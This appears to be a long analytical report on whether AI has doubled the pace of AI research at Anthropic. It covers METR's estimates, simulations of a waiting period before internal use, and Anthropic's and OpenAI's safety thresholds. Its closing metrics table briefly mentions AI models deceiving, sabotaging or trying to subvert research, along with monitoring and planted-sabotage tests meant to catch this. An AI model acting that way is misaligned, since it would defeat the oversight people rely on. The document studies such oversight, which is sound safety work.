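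If extra compute let Anthropic scale up experiments in step with its researchers, doubling overall progress would take a labour uplift of only 2.5 instead of 5.3, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's central estimate for the spring was also about 2.5. Progress could therefore double with a much smaller speedup than the twelvefold one that staff reported.

### Other causes to rule out

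A share such as 80 percent means little without an estimate of what the other causes contributed. Growth in compute or staff counts as a cause of the speedup only if it was faster than in the baseline period. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which multiplies research effort by about 1.6 a year on Greenblatt's exponents. If compute was already tripling every year in 2024, that growth contributed to the old pace and can't explain why progress is faster now.

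Some of these inputs may have grown faster. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. More revenue pays for more compute and more researchers. dprkay guesses that the number of capabilities researchers is growing by 1.5 to 2 times a year. If that is right, an analyst would still need to know how that rate compares with the rate in 2024, and whether the new researchers are as good as the earlier ones.

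A slow baseline can make progress appear to accelerate even if nobody works faster. Suppose a company's research advances by 20 points a year, but training problems keep 5 points of improvement out of its models in the first year. The company fixes the problems and releases the missing improvements in the second year. Its models improve by 15 points and then by 25, which looks like a multiplier of 1.67.

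The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks something like this explains why OpenAI's pretraining suddenly improved in 2026. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period as two years of research coming to fruition at once, and OpenAI also had unused compute to draw on. gw considers this the default explanation, though not necessarily the full one. The argument is about OpenAI, but METR also raised the possibility of a slow baseline at Anthropic.

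The effect of a new training method is harder to separate from the effect of AI's help. nostalgebraist's explanation is that reasoning training sped Anthropic up. To test it, an analyst would need to know when Anthropic scaled up this training and how much of the gain came from it. METR may have seen such evidence, but it reports that much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it.

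Data from other companies offer a further check, since AI should speed up research wherever people use it heavily. In November, OpenAI published data on its own staff in *Research acceleration* (2026). *Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026), a forum commentary on those data, points out that code per contributor had risen about eightfold while experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. Grendel1209 takes this as evidence against METR's conclusion, because OpenAI's models are not far behind Anthropic's and should have produced a similar speedup.

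The flat number of experiments is what we would expect if OpenAI's researchers had run short of compute, and it shows why an eightfold increase in code can't be treated as an eightfold increase in research. It is weaker evidence that research hasn't sped up at all, because researchers may be running larger experiments or choosing better ones, neither of which would raise the count. Anthropic may also have given its researchers more compute than OpenAI did, in which case the same AI tools would have sped up Anthropic's progress more.

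## Simulating a delay before internal use

If AI speeds up the research that produces the next AI, a company can slow progress by keeping its newest model out of that research for a while. On 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a law requiring a company that trains a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future frontier models. The wait would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen it substantially. Anthropic committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment.

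Two days later, Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, simulated such a rule with the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. They found that a 60-day wait would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 126 days, and a 14-day wait by 37. These are estimates of Δ, the shift in a milestone's date, for a decision about internal deployment.

### Amodei's case for the rule

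In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his reasons was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He hoped that "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical capabilities would greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

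Amodei's November essay discusses recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. He describes this as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI for routine jobs such as writing code to filter training data. At the other, a model would build its successor without any human understanding what it was doing, which he thinks no company should allow. He proposes the waiting period as a limit between these extremes. Companies could still use AI in their research, but each new model would start contributing later. He compares the rule to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". He still opposes a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

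A delay of 126 days is about four months, and Gould and Bostock conclude that Amodei's proposals in their current form would not provide an extra year or two. That is a fair criticism of a 60-day wait, but Amodei's outline for legislation also has a separate principle on pacing the frontier, and the agency could make the wait much longer.

### How the simulation works

The AI Futures Project published the simulation, called the AI Futures Model, in December 2025 to replace the one behind *AI 2027*. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, the model tracks coding and research taste, two abilities that AI needs to take over AI research. Research taste is judgment about which directions to pursue, which experiments to run and what to learn from the results.

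Both abilities grow with effective compute, which measures the combined effect of larger training runs and better algorithms. Better coding lets a company run experiments faster, until it runs short of computing power. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. More and better experiments lead to better algorithms, although each improvement takes more research effort than the last. Better algorithms then raise the effective compute of the next AI, which codes better and has better taste, and the cycle repeats.

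The simulation records when AI passes certain milestones:

- An Automated Coder could replace a company's entire coding staff.
- A Superhuman AI Researcher also has the research taste of the best human researcher, so it could replace everyone who works on AI research.
- A Top-Expert-Dominating AI matches or beats the leading human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work.
- A superintelligence is further ahead still. Its lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional.

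The modellers' date for the first milestone depends on how much effective compute they think an Automated Coder needs. They originally estimated this by extending METR's time-horizon trend and guessing how long a horizon full automation would require. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

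A simplified version of the uplift method uses three of Kokotajlo's median guesses: that coding uplift was 2, that the gain (uplift minus 1) doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028. With a doubling time of about 3.5 months, calculated from surveys of Anthropic's staff, it arrives in about November 2027.

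After the Automated Coder, the result depends mostly on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find. If it does, each doubling of AI's capabilities can take less time than the one before, even without more computing power. If it doesn't, progress may stall until the company gets more chips. The modellers run the simulation many times with different parameter values to get a range of dates. They write that only some of the values come from data and the rest are "intuitive guesses".

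A waiting period changes which AI does the research. Normally, the newest AI starts coding and choosing experiments as soon as the company has trained it. With a 60-day wait, the company has to use the AI that was its newest 60 days ago.

### Why the delay is longer than the wait, but still short

A made-up example shows how waiting 60 days before using each new AI internally can delay superintelligence by about 120 days. Suppose a company goes through ten generations of AI on the way to superintelligence. Each generation makes research 25 percent faster than the previous one did, and each takes longer than 60 days to replace. During each wait, the company does research with the previous AI, at 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the speed it could have had. In 60 days it does work that would otherwise have taken 48, so it loses 12 days per generation, or 120 days over ten generations.

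The delay exceeds 60 days because the company waits again for every new model. It is far below 600 days, the total length of the ten waits, because research continues during each wait. I chose the numbers to land near the published result, and the delay depends heavily on how much each generation speeds up research. If each generation made research only 10 percent faster than the last, the ten waits would delay progress by about 55 days, compared with 200 days at 50 percent.

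In the AI Futures Project's own estimates, the delay is longer for later milestones. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projects that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by about two months and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. These are medians of wide distributions. They agree well with Gould and Bostock's figures, but both come from the same simulation, so the agreement is little evidence that the simulation is right.

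Longer waits seem to give diminishing returns. In Gould and Bostock's results, the first 14 days of waiting produce 37 days of delay, or 2.6 days for each day of waiting. The next 46 days of waiting add 89 days of delay, or 1.9 days each. One likely reason is that a longer wait slows progress, so an AI from 60 days ago is less outdated than it would be if progress had continued at full speed. Even if every further day of waiting added 1.9 days, delaying superintelligence by a year would take a wait of about six months. In August, the AI Futures Project had already raised the idea of letting companies use only AIs trained at least nine months earlier for their research.

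In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), a critic of the plan, counts by generations instead, assuming six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add up to a delay of 84 days only if research stopped during each wait. The simulated delay is less than half of that.

The same project's modelling gives very different results for other ways of slowing down. Amodei also disclosed in his essay that Anthropic had delayed a training run (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. By contrast, Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via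 Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent of a company's compute from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by a year.

A cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, while a delay before internal use has more effect as AI takes over more of the work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) say they would ideally combine the two for this reason.

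### What could make the real delay different

The 126-day estimate applies only if whoever would reach superintelligence first obeys the rule. Anthropic's 14-day commitment binds only Anthropic. Suppose Anthropic would otherwise reach superintelligence ten days before OpenAI. If Anthropic alone waits and loses 37 days, OpenAI gets there first, and the milestone is delayed by only ten days. If OpenAI would have been first anyway, the milestone isn't delayed at all. Anthropic could also sell a new model during the 14 days, since its commitment covers only its own capabilities research. A competitor could then use that model to speed up its research before Anthropic did.

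A law would bind American competitors but not Chinese ones. Chinese companies might still slow down somewhat, because slower American companies would leave them weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) point out in *How to pace the US frontier*. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the US's real advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China, not a few months' lead in research. If so, a four-month delay would hurt the US less than a comparison of release dates suggests. Neither argument changes the simulated delay of 126 days, but both matter to a government deciding whether to accept it.

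Companies could also find ways around the rule. Lifland's estimates generously assume that it covers every incremental improvement, but Amodei's version covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". A company could therefore release many small upgrades internally, none of them large enough to trigger a wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so that small upgrades add up. Under this proposal, the wait would start when the developer filed a digital fingerprint of the exact version with an auditor. Otherwise a company could start the wait with an early version and use a much better one when it ended.

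That proposal would let developers keep training a model while it waits. annawang considered blocking further training too, but worried that developers would then submit fewer versions for testing. Algorithms would also keep improving in the meantime, so the next training run could produce a larger jump.

The simulation's last step, translating AI research ability into general ability, is also doubtful, and its authors call it very rough. Tadepalli (2026) notes in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that many people who expect slower progress dispute this step. They think AI could become superhuman at AI research and still need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect. If they are right, superintelligence is further away than the simulation suggests, and pausing the use of AI for research may delay it by less, because research would not be the bottleneck.

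Finally, the number of days doesn't measure how much safer the world becomes. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In a scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research early on reduces it to 51 percent without delaying any capability, so Δ would be zero. But a company could wait 60 days for every model and learn little if it did no extra safety work. Amodei's wording at least allows safety researchers to use the new model during the wait, which would give them better tools than their colleagues in capabilities research.

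### The forecast that missed

The AI Futures Project could check its simulation against METR's November assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's figures implied AI was speeding up progress by 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the project had published forecasts from the simulation using each author's preferred parameters. Even in the most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, there was less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least that much in November.

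The authors looked for the cause in both the simulation's parameter values and its structure. They call this analysis "highly preliminary" and reached no strong conclusions. The first possible cause they list involves coding by AI that is just below the Automated Coder level.

They also reweighted the simulation by keeping the original distributions of parameter values but discarding every run in which the acceleration did not match METR's figures. In the remaining runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, only three months away. In most of these runs, AI had unusually good research taste. In the median case, its taste already matched that of a median human researcher by September 2026.

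Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2 in May moved the predicted dates later. Many of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been accelerating very steeply, and the May requirement favoured those with slower growth.

They also used methods other than the filtered simulation. A simpler extrapolation of research taste gave July or September 2027, and most of the other methods gave dates between late 2027 and mid-2028. All the authors now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they put the chance of a Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

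This was a shift of about a year or more for Kokotajlo, who in August had given the Superhuman AI Researcher a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029. Lifland's expected date for the Superhuman AI Researcher must have moved earlier by even more, at least two years, because his August median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He asks why forecasters were so sensitive to the exact points on one company's graph when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their faster pace for months. He thinks much of the November revision was a correction people should have made earlier.

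### What one miss can show

An event forecast at 4 percent should happen about one time in 25. If the project had made ten independent forecasts of this kind, the chance of at least one such surprise would have been one in three. But the pace of acceleration is central to the simulation, so a surprise there deserves more attention than one about a side issue.

How much the miss counts against the simulation also depends on whether 1.7 is correct. Suppose a rival model had given a 40 percent chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7. If we knew the acceleration was that high, the evidence would favour the rival by ten to one. But METR's figures are uncertain. Suppose a report like METR's would appear 80 percent of the time if the acceleration was that high, and 20 percent of the time if it was lower. The AI Futures Model gives the report a probability of 0.04 × 0.8 + 0.96 × 0.2, or 22 percent.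 The rival gives it 44 percent, so the evidence favours the rival by only about two to one.

The true figure may be lower. If Anthropic's speedup came from adopting reasoning training late, as nostalgebraist suggests, the simulation may have been accurate. Tadepalli points to a survey in which OpenAI's median researcher would give up 30 percent of the team's compute, or 40 percent of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. He calculates that this implies a labour uplift of about 1.3 and an overall acceleration of only 1.10 to 1.12. The comparison with GPT-5.2 leaves out whatever that model already contributed, and Tadepalli expects the true uplift to be higher, but 1.1 is still far below 1.7.

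Other evidence suggests that the project's forecasts may have been too fast in some respects. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projected time horizons with data on tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent reliability, horizons projected from capability scores are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant ratio would not affect the growth rate, but Naam finds that OpenAI's measured horizon also grew much more slowly than the projected horizons from June to October.

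The simulation has so many adjustable parameters that it can accommodate evidence in either direction. The December 2025 version put full coding automation three to five years later than the previous version, mostly because it modelled AI's contribution to research differently. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates earlier again. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he lowered the time horizon it would need from three years to one after seeing what Claude Opus 4.6 could do. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the milestone forward by about six months.

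Each revision may have been reasonable, but when authors can refit a simulation after every surprise, its match to the data they refitted it to is weak evidence that it is accurate. In August, they found it somewhat encouraging that their three methods for dating the Automated Coder gave similar answers. However, the methods fed into the same simulation, so their agreement couldn't reveal a mistake in the parts they shared.

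Filtering has a similar weakness, because it selects the parameter values that best reproduce the new observation even if something outside the simulation caused that observation. If Anthropic sped up partly because it gave researchers much more compute for experiments, runs with unusually good research taste could match the acceleration for the wrong reason. Those runs would predict that progress will keep speeding up as taste improves, when it might slow down once Anthropic had no more chips to give researchers.

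In the filtered runs, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's in September. Researchers can check separately whether this is true, and the evidence is mixed. In TasteVal, the best AI model chose experiments more efficiently than the recruited experts, but METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

The effect of a waiting period depends on the same parameters. If the simulation underestimates how much each new AI adds to research, it also underestimates how much a company loses by working with an older one, and a 60-day wait could delay superintelligence by more than 126 days. If most of Anthropic's speedup came from compute or a new training method, the older AI would be nearly as useful, and the delay would be shorter.

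## Comparing an estimate with a company's safety threshold

Some of Anthropic's commitments under its safety policy depend on whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. METR's benchmark estimate for Anthropic was 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval includes 2, someone has to judge whether the estimate counts as a doubling.

### The doubling threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists capabilities that call for stronger safety measures. One is the ability to automate research, especially AI research. Anthropic would meet this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there were a "dramatic acceleration" in AI progress that probably came from automating AI R&D.

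The test for a dramatic acceleration has two parts. First, Anthropic must "observe or expect" overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without significant help from AI. This faster rate must also be double the fastest one it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models. Second, it must be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or compute, is substantially responsible for the doubling, so that progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

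Anthropic explains in a footnote what it means by doubling. If training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a normal year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate it would grow 81-fold, as much as in two normal years. Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. Anthropic clarified this in April because the February version had described the threshold as fitting two years of 2018–2024 progress into one, which readers could take to mean doubling either the rate of progress or researchers' productivity.

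The choice of baseline could decide whether Anthropic has met the threshold. METR compared the recent pace with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy refers to the fastest extended period, and some periods look fast by chance. Suppose capabilities rose steadily by 15 points a year, with a new model every four months and a standard deviation of 2 points around the trend. The slope of a line through three successive models would have a standard error of about 4 points a year, so the fastest of three such periods would, on average, appear to rise by about 18.6 points a year. A current pace of 29 points a year would be 1.9 times the average pace but only 1.6 times the apparent pace of the fastest period.

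The comparison with the expected rate could be stricter still. If AI causes 80 percent of the acceleration, as METR guessed, a pace double the old one is only 1.67 times what it would be without AI. At that share, the pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to be double the pace without AI. But Anthropic asks only that automation be substantially responsible for the doubling, which suggests that it didn't intend AI to account for all of it.

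Anthropic therefore set a low standard of proof for the cause of the acceleration. METR's 80 percent would meet it, and Tadepalli's 44 percent probably would too. An explanation like nostalgebraist's, in which Anthropic had a one-time gain from a new training method, would not meet it, because it gives no reason to expect further acceleration. Anthropic didn't say how sure it must be about the size of the acceleration.

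### What Anthropic would have to do

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop training, though it once would have, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Under the earlier policy, the company would stop training any AI that reached a certain capability level unless it could be certain the AI would be safe. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

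For this threshold, Anthropic now plans to fund ambitious security research and keep logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems. It also plans to assess its models' alignment systematically and improve its own attempts to break its safeguards. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pursue the relevant goals in the company's Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls these goals public but "not hard commitments".

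The requirement for outside review is firmer. If a Risk Report covers a model past the threshold and the public version leaves out information a safety researcher would need to judge the risk, Anthropic must give at least one outside reviewer a version with only legally necessary redactions. It asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days, including on whether the redactions in the public version are justified.

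If Anthropic has clear evidence that no rival will soon develop a model past the threshold, it also commits to making a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Otherwise, it recommends that standard for the whole industry but doesn't promise to meet it alone.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer give final approval to each Risk Report, and the officer interprets the policy where it requires judgment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, receive the report afterwards. Their approval is needed only if Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk that other companies' models already pose.

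### From "not yet" to "may imminently"

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* concluded that the risk from automated R&D was very low. In its review that May, METR (2026) objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it.

Anthropic wrote in its August *Risk Report* that help from AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (quoted in Brinsa). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production software. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a commentary on the report, notes that Anthropic's data showed capabilities growing faster than linearly, but that the company judged this to fall short of a doubling. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release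 stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic still considered the risk of the most serious harms low and was not slowing development broadly.

The private version, which METR read, was less definite. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

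The public sentence fairly stated Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close the guess was to the threshold and that Anthropic thought it might already have passed the threshold. Later disclosures would have done little to correct the impression that a doubling was not close. In late September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz.

On 5 November, METR published its review of the August report. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the "early warning threshold" by then, which presumably refers to the doubling. The review became public 113 days after 15 July. In that time, a company progressing at twice its old pace makes more than seven months of progress at the old pace.

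That same week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who quotes the filing, concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Her conclusion relies on METR's overall judgment that the pace has about doubled. METR based that judgment on redacted evidence as well as the 1.9 figure.

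The filing and Cotra's reading are closer than they seem. Under the policy, Anthropic meets the threshold if it *expects* a doubling that is plausibly due to AI, so a company confident that it would meet the threshold next month would already have met it. The word "may" in the filing avoids implying that Anthropic has done so. "May" is also standard in such filings, where companies list many possible risks because investors can sue over omissions. The change from "not yet" to "may imminently" is therefore weak evidence of how much Anthropic's own estimate changed between August and November.

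### Three ways to decide

Anthropic could base its decision on whether the central estimate exceeds 2, whether one end of the interval does, or whether the probability that the multiplier exceeds 2 is above a chosen level. Suppose the multiplier is equally likely to be above or below 1.9 and has a 95 percent chance of lying between 1.5 and 2.8. A bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a wider upper half to match the interval, then gives about a 40 percent chance that the multiplier exceeds 2. The table shows the result of applying each rule. The last column gives the lowest central estimate that would trigger the rule if the interval kept the same proportions.

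| Anthropic declares a doubling if | Decision at 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | Central estimate needed |
|---|---|---|
| the lower bound exceeds 2 | No | 2.5 |
| the central estimate reaches 2 | No | 2.0 |
| the chance of exceeding 2 is at least 25% | Yes | 1.75 |
| the chance of exceeding 2 is at least 10% | Yes | 1.55 |
| the upper bound exceeds 2 | Yes | 1.36 |

The same measurement leads to opposite decisions depending on whether a company uses the upper or lower bound of its estimate. A company using the upper bound would have declared a doubling when its best guess was an acceleration by a factor of only 1.36, while one using the lower bound would wait until its best guess was 2.5.

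Which rule is best depends on the cost of each mistake. Let *q* be the probability that progress has doubled, *F* the cost of a false alarm and *M* the cost of missing a real doubling. Declaring a doubling has an expected cost of (1 − *q*) × *F*, and not declaring one has an expected cost of *q* × *M*. Declaring is therefore better when

*q* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the company should declare a doubling when one is more likely than not, which is roughly what the central-estimate rule does. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10 percent chance of a doubling is enough. At a 40 percent chance, the company should declare a doubling if a miss is more than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

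In response to a false alarm, Anthropic would do some security work, monitoring and outside review earlier than necessary, but it intends to do much of that work anyway. If it missed a real doubling, its models could be helping to build their successors quickly while those measures were still incomplete. It is hard to believe that missing a doubling would be less than 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so the benchmark estimate alone seems enough to justify acting as if Anthropic had met the threshold.

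Declaring too early has drawbacks. If Anthropic announced a dramatic acceleration that turned out to be a single jump, people might take its next warning less seriously. Competitors might also conclude that automating research works and put more effort into it. These drawbacks are a reason to declare when the probability of having crossed the threshold reaches a level such as 25 percent, rather than when the upper bound of the estimate crosses it, which would happen at a probability of only 2.5 percent.

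The calculation changes if the company has to stop training. Stopping by mistake could do far more harm than some premature monitoring. If it did as much harm as missing a real doubling, the company would need at least a 50 percent chance of a doubling to justify stopping. A company can therefore reasonably start different measures at different probabilities. Anthropic allows for something similar when it writes that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might make sense, with less demanding measures attached.

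Waiting for certainty can also take a long time. Suppose the true multiplier is 2.2. For the lower bound to exceed 2, the uncertainty below the central estimate would have to shrink from about 21 percent to 9 percent. With new models arriving at the same rate, that would take about ten more months of scores, even if the earlier pace were known exactly. In those ten months, Anthropic would make as much progress as it would have made in nearly two years at the old pace.

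The lower-bound rule also rewards a company for measuring badly, because noisier data widen the interval and postpone the decision. With the upper bound, noisier data bring the decision forward, so the company has a reason to measure better.

### The company as its own judge

Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a significantly redacted report only if Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. A company that wanted to avoid the review could conclude that it was still at 1.9, just below the threshold. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review whatever Anthropic concludes. This limits the problem, but only if the trust is willing to intervene.

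A company has many ways to reach the answer it prefers. In April, different choices of trend and break date gave Anthropic multipliers from 1.86 to 4.3. There is no evidence that it chose the lowest figure to stay under the threshold of 2, and it had good statistical reasons to distrust the highest. But the staff who made the choice could see whether each option was above or below the threshold.

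Anthropic has reasons to prefer a high estimate as well as reasons to prefer a low one. Before a share sale, it may want to tell investors that its AI is speeding up its own research. Amodei has also made acceleration a central part of his case for slowing the whole industry. An outsider therefore can't correct for self-interest by always raising the company's estimate a little.

How much an outside review helps depends on its terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. The reviewers had seen only the internal version of the report. Anthropic made no redactions, and its comments did not change their conclusions. Even an unused veto affects what readers can infer, because they wouldn't see a review that a company had blocked. For the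 November assessment, METR could at least disclose that there were redactions.

After METR published its assessment, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a post that Brinsa quotes. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but repeated the company's argument that the details could help rivals go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, though it is "hard to say" by exactly how much.

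The risk of helping rivals may justify withholding training metrics, but it is a much weaker reason for the wording of the August report. If the report had said "roughly two" instead of "not yet by a factor of 2", competitors would have learned almost nothing about how to speed up their own research, especially since Anthropic had already announced that AI was making its research significantly faster. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which could let legislators see even the detailed evidence without giving it to competitors.

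### OpenAI's thresholds

OpenAI's equivalent policy is its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement as one of its risk categories, with two levels. A model reaches the High level if its effect, compared with 2024, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. OpenAI must then have strong security controls.

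A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. An early sign would be an agent that is better than human research scientists. A late sign would be several months in which a whole generation of model improvement takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. OpenAI would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

On Greenblatt's formula, doubling the pace of progress takes a labour uplift of about 5.3, while a fivefold pace takes about 34. If OpenAI had METR's estimate for Anthropic, every rule in the table would give the same answer, because even the upper bound of 2.8 is far below 5. But such a high threshold gives a late warning. If progress had to continue at five times the 2024 pace for three months before OpenAI acted, the company would already have made as much progress as in 15 months at the 2024 pace. The early sign could prompt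 action sooner, but OpenAI would have to judge whether an agent is superhuman.

Reaching the Critical level has a stricter consequence, so OpenAI has reason to demand more evidence for it than Anthropic needs for a doubling. The High level must then provide the earlier warning, but OpenAI's accounts of AI in its own research show how hard that level is to assess. Its agents do about three days of work for each day of human work, which seems like more than one assistant per researcher. But its median researcher would give up only 40 percent of the team's staff to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. If 60 people with the new AI are worth 100 with the old one, the improvement is worth about two thirds of a colleague for each person who remains. Neither figure establishes whether OpenAI has reached the High level, because the first doesn't measure the quality of the agents' work and the second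 uses GPT-5.2 as its baseline instead of 2024.

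## Designing estimates that can be checked

When Anthropic wrote in August that AI had "not yet" doubled its pace of research, readers had no earlier forecast to compare the claim with and could not see most of the data. A company could make such statements easier to check by deciding what it will measure, and how, before it deploys a model. Researchers have published detailed proposals for what companies should record, who should make forecasts and when.

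### Recording what companies already know

Some disputes about acceleration persist because outsiders lack basic records. Tadepalli, for example, had to infer from Anthropic's incentives how much compute it gave its researchers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics that would replace many such guesses. Companies would collect most of them, with some help from outsiders.

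| Metric | What it would reveal | Who besides the company could help | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | Which research tasks AI could do | Outside testers | High |
| Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Outside researchers | Moderate |
| Planted sabotage in a test environment | Whether the company's oversight would catch it | | Low to moderate |
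| Misalignment tests | How prone AI is to deceive or sabotage | Outside testers | High |
| Compute needed for a fixed score | The pace of progress in efficiency | Outside researchers | Moderate to high |
| Staff surveys | How useful each team finds AI | Outside survey designers | High |
| Surveys on major decisions | How much AI influences them | Governments, through confidential reports | Low to moderate |
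| Automatic logs of researchers' time | Which work AI has taken over | Outside software developers | Moderate |
| Defects in AI-written work | What human review misses | | Low to moderate |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether research needs closer oversight | Governments, through confidential reports | Low to moderate |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether AI is replacing people or widening gaps between them | Outsiders, from public sources | Moderate to high |
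| Division of compute between uses | Whether more goes to AI working inside the company | Governments, and outsiders roughly | Moderate to high |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether machines are replacing labour | Governments, through confidential reports | High |
| List of what AI may do without approval | How much autonomy the company allows | | Moderate to high |

Most of these metrics concern automation and oversight rather than speed. The most direct measure of speed is the compute needed to reach a fixed score. If a score that took 100 units of compute last year takes 50 this year, efficiency has doubled. However, this doesn't show whether AI caused the gain.

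If Anthropic published how much compute its researchers had for experiments before and after October 2025, Tadepalli and METR could settle much of their disagreement about AI's share. Researchers could use time logs to test Kwa's assumptions about how well code can replace other research work.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly proposes counting the experiments that AI agents run and tracking the agents' error rates and the kinds of problem that researchers hand over to them. It also calls for common reporting standards that protect confidential details. Without common definitions, one company might count an agent's supervised experiments as automated while another might not.

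Most of the data would cost little to collect, since companies already track spending and compute. Disclosure is the larger problem. A detailed breakdown of compute would show competitors which research a company is prioritizing, and software that records researchers' screens would intrude on their privacy.

Chan and colleagues warn that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations check or collect the figures. For example, a company could classify an agent's computing as ordinary testing. An auditor with access to the job records would have a good chance of noticing.

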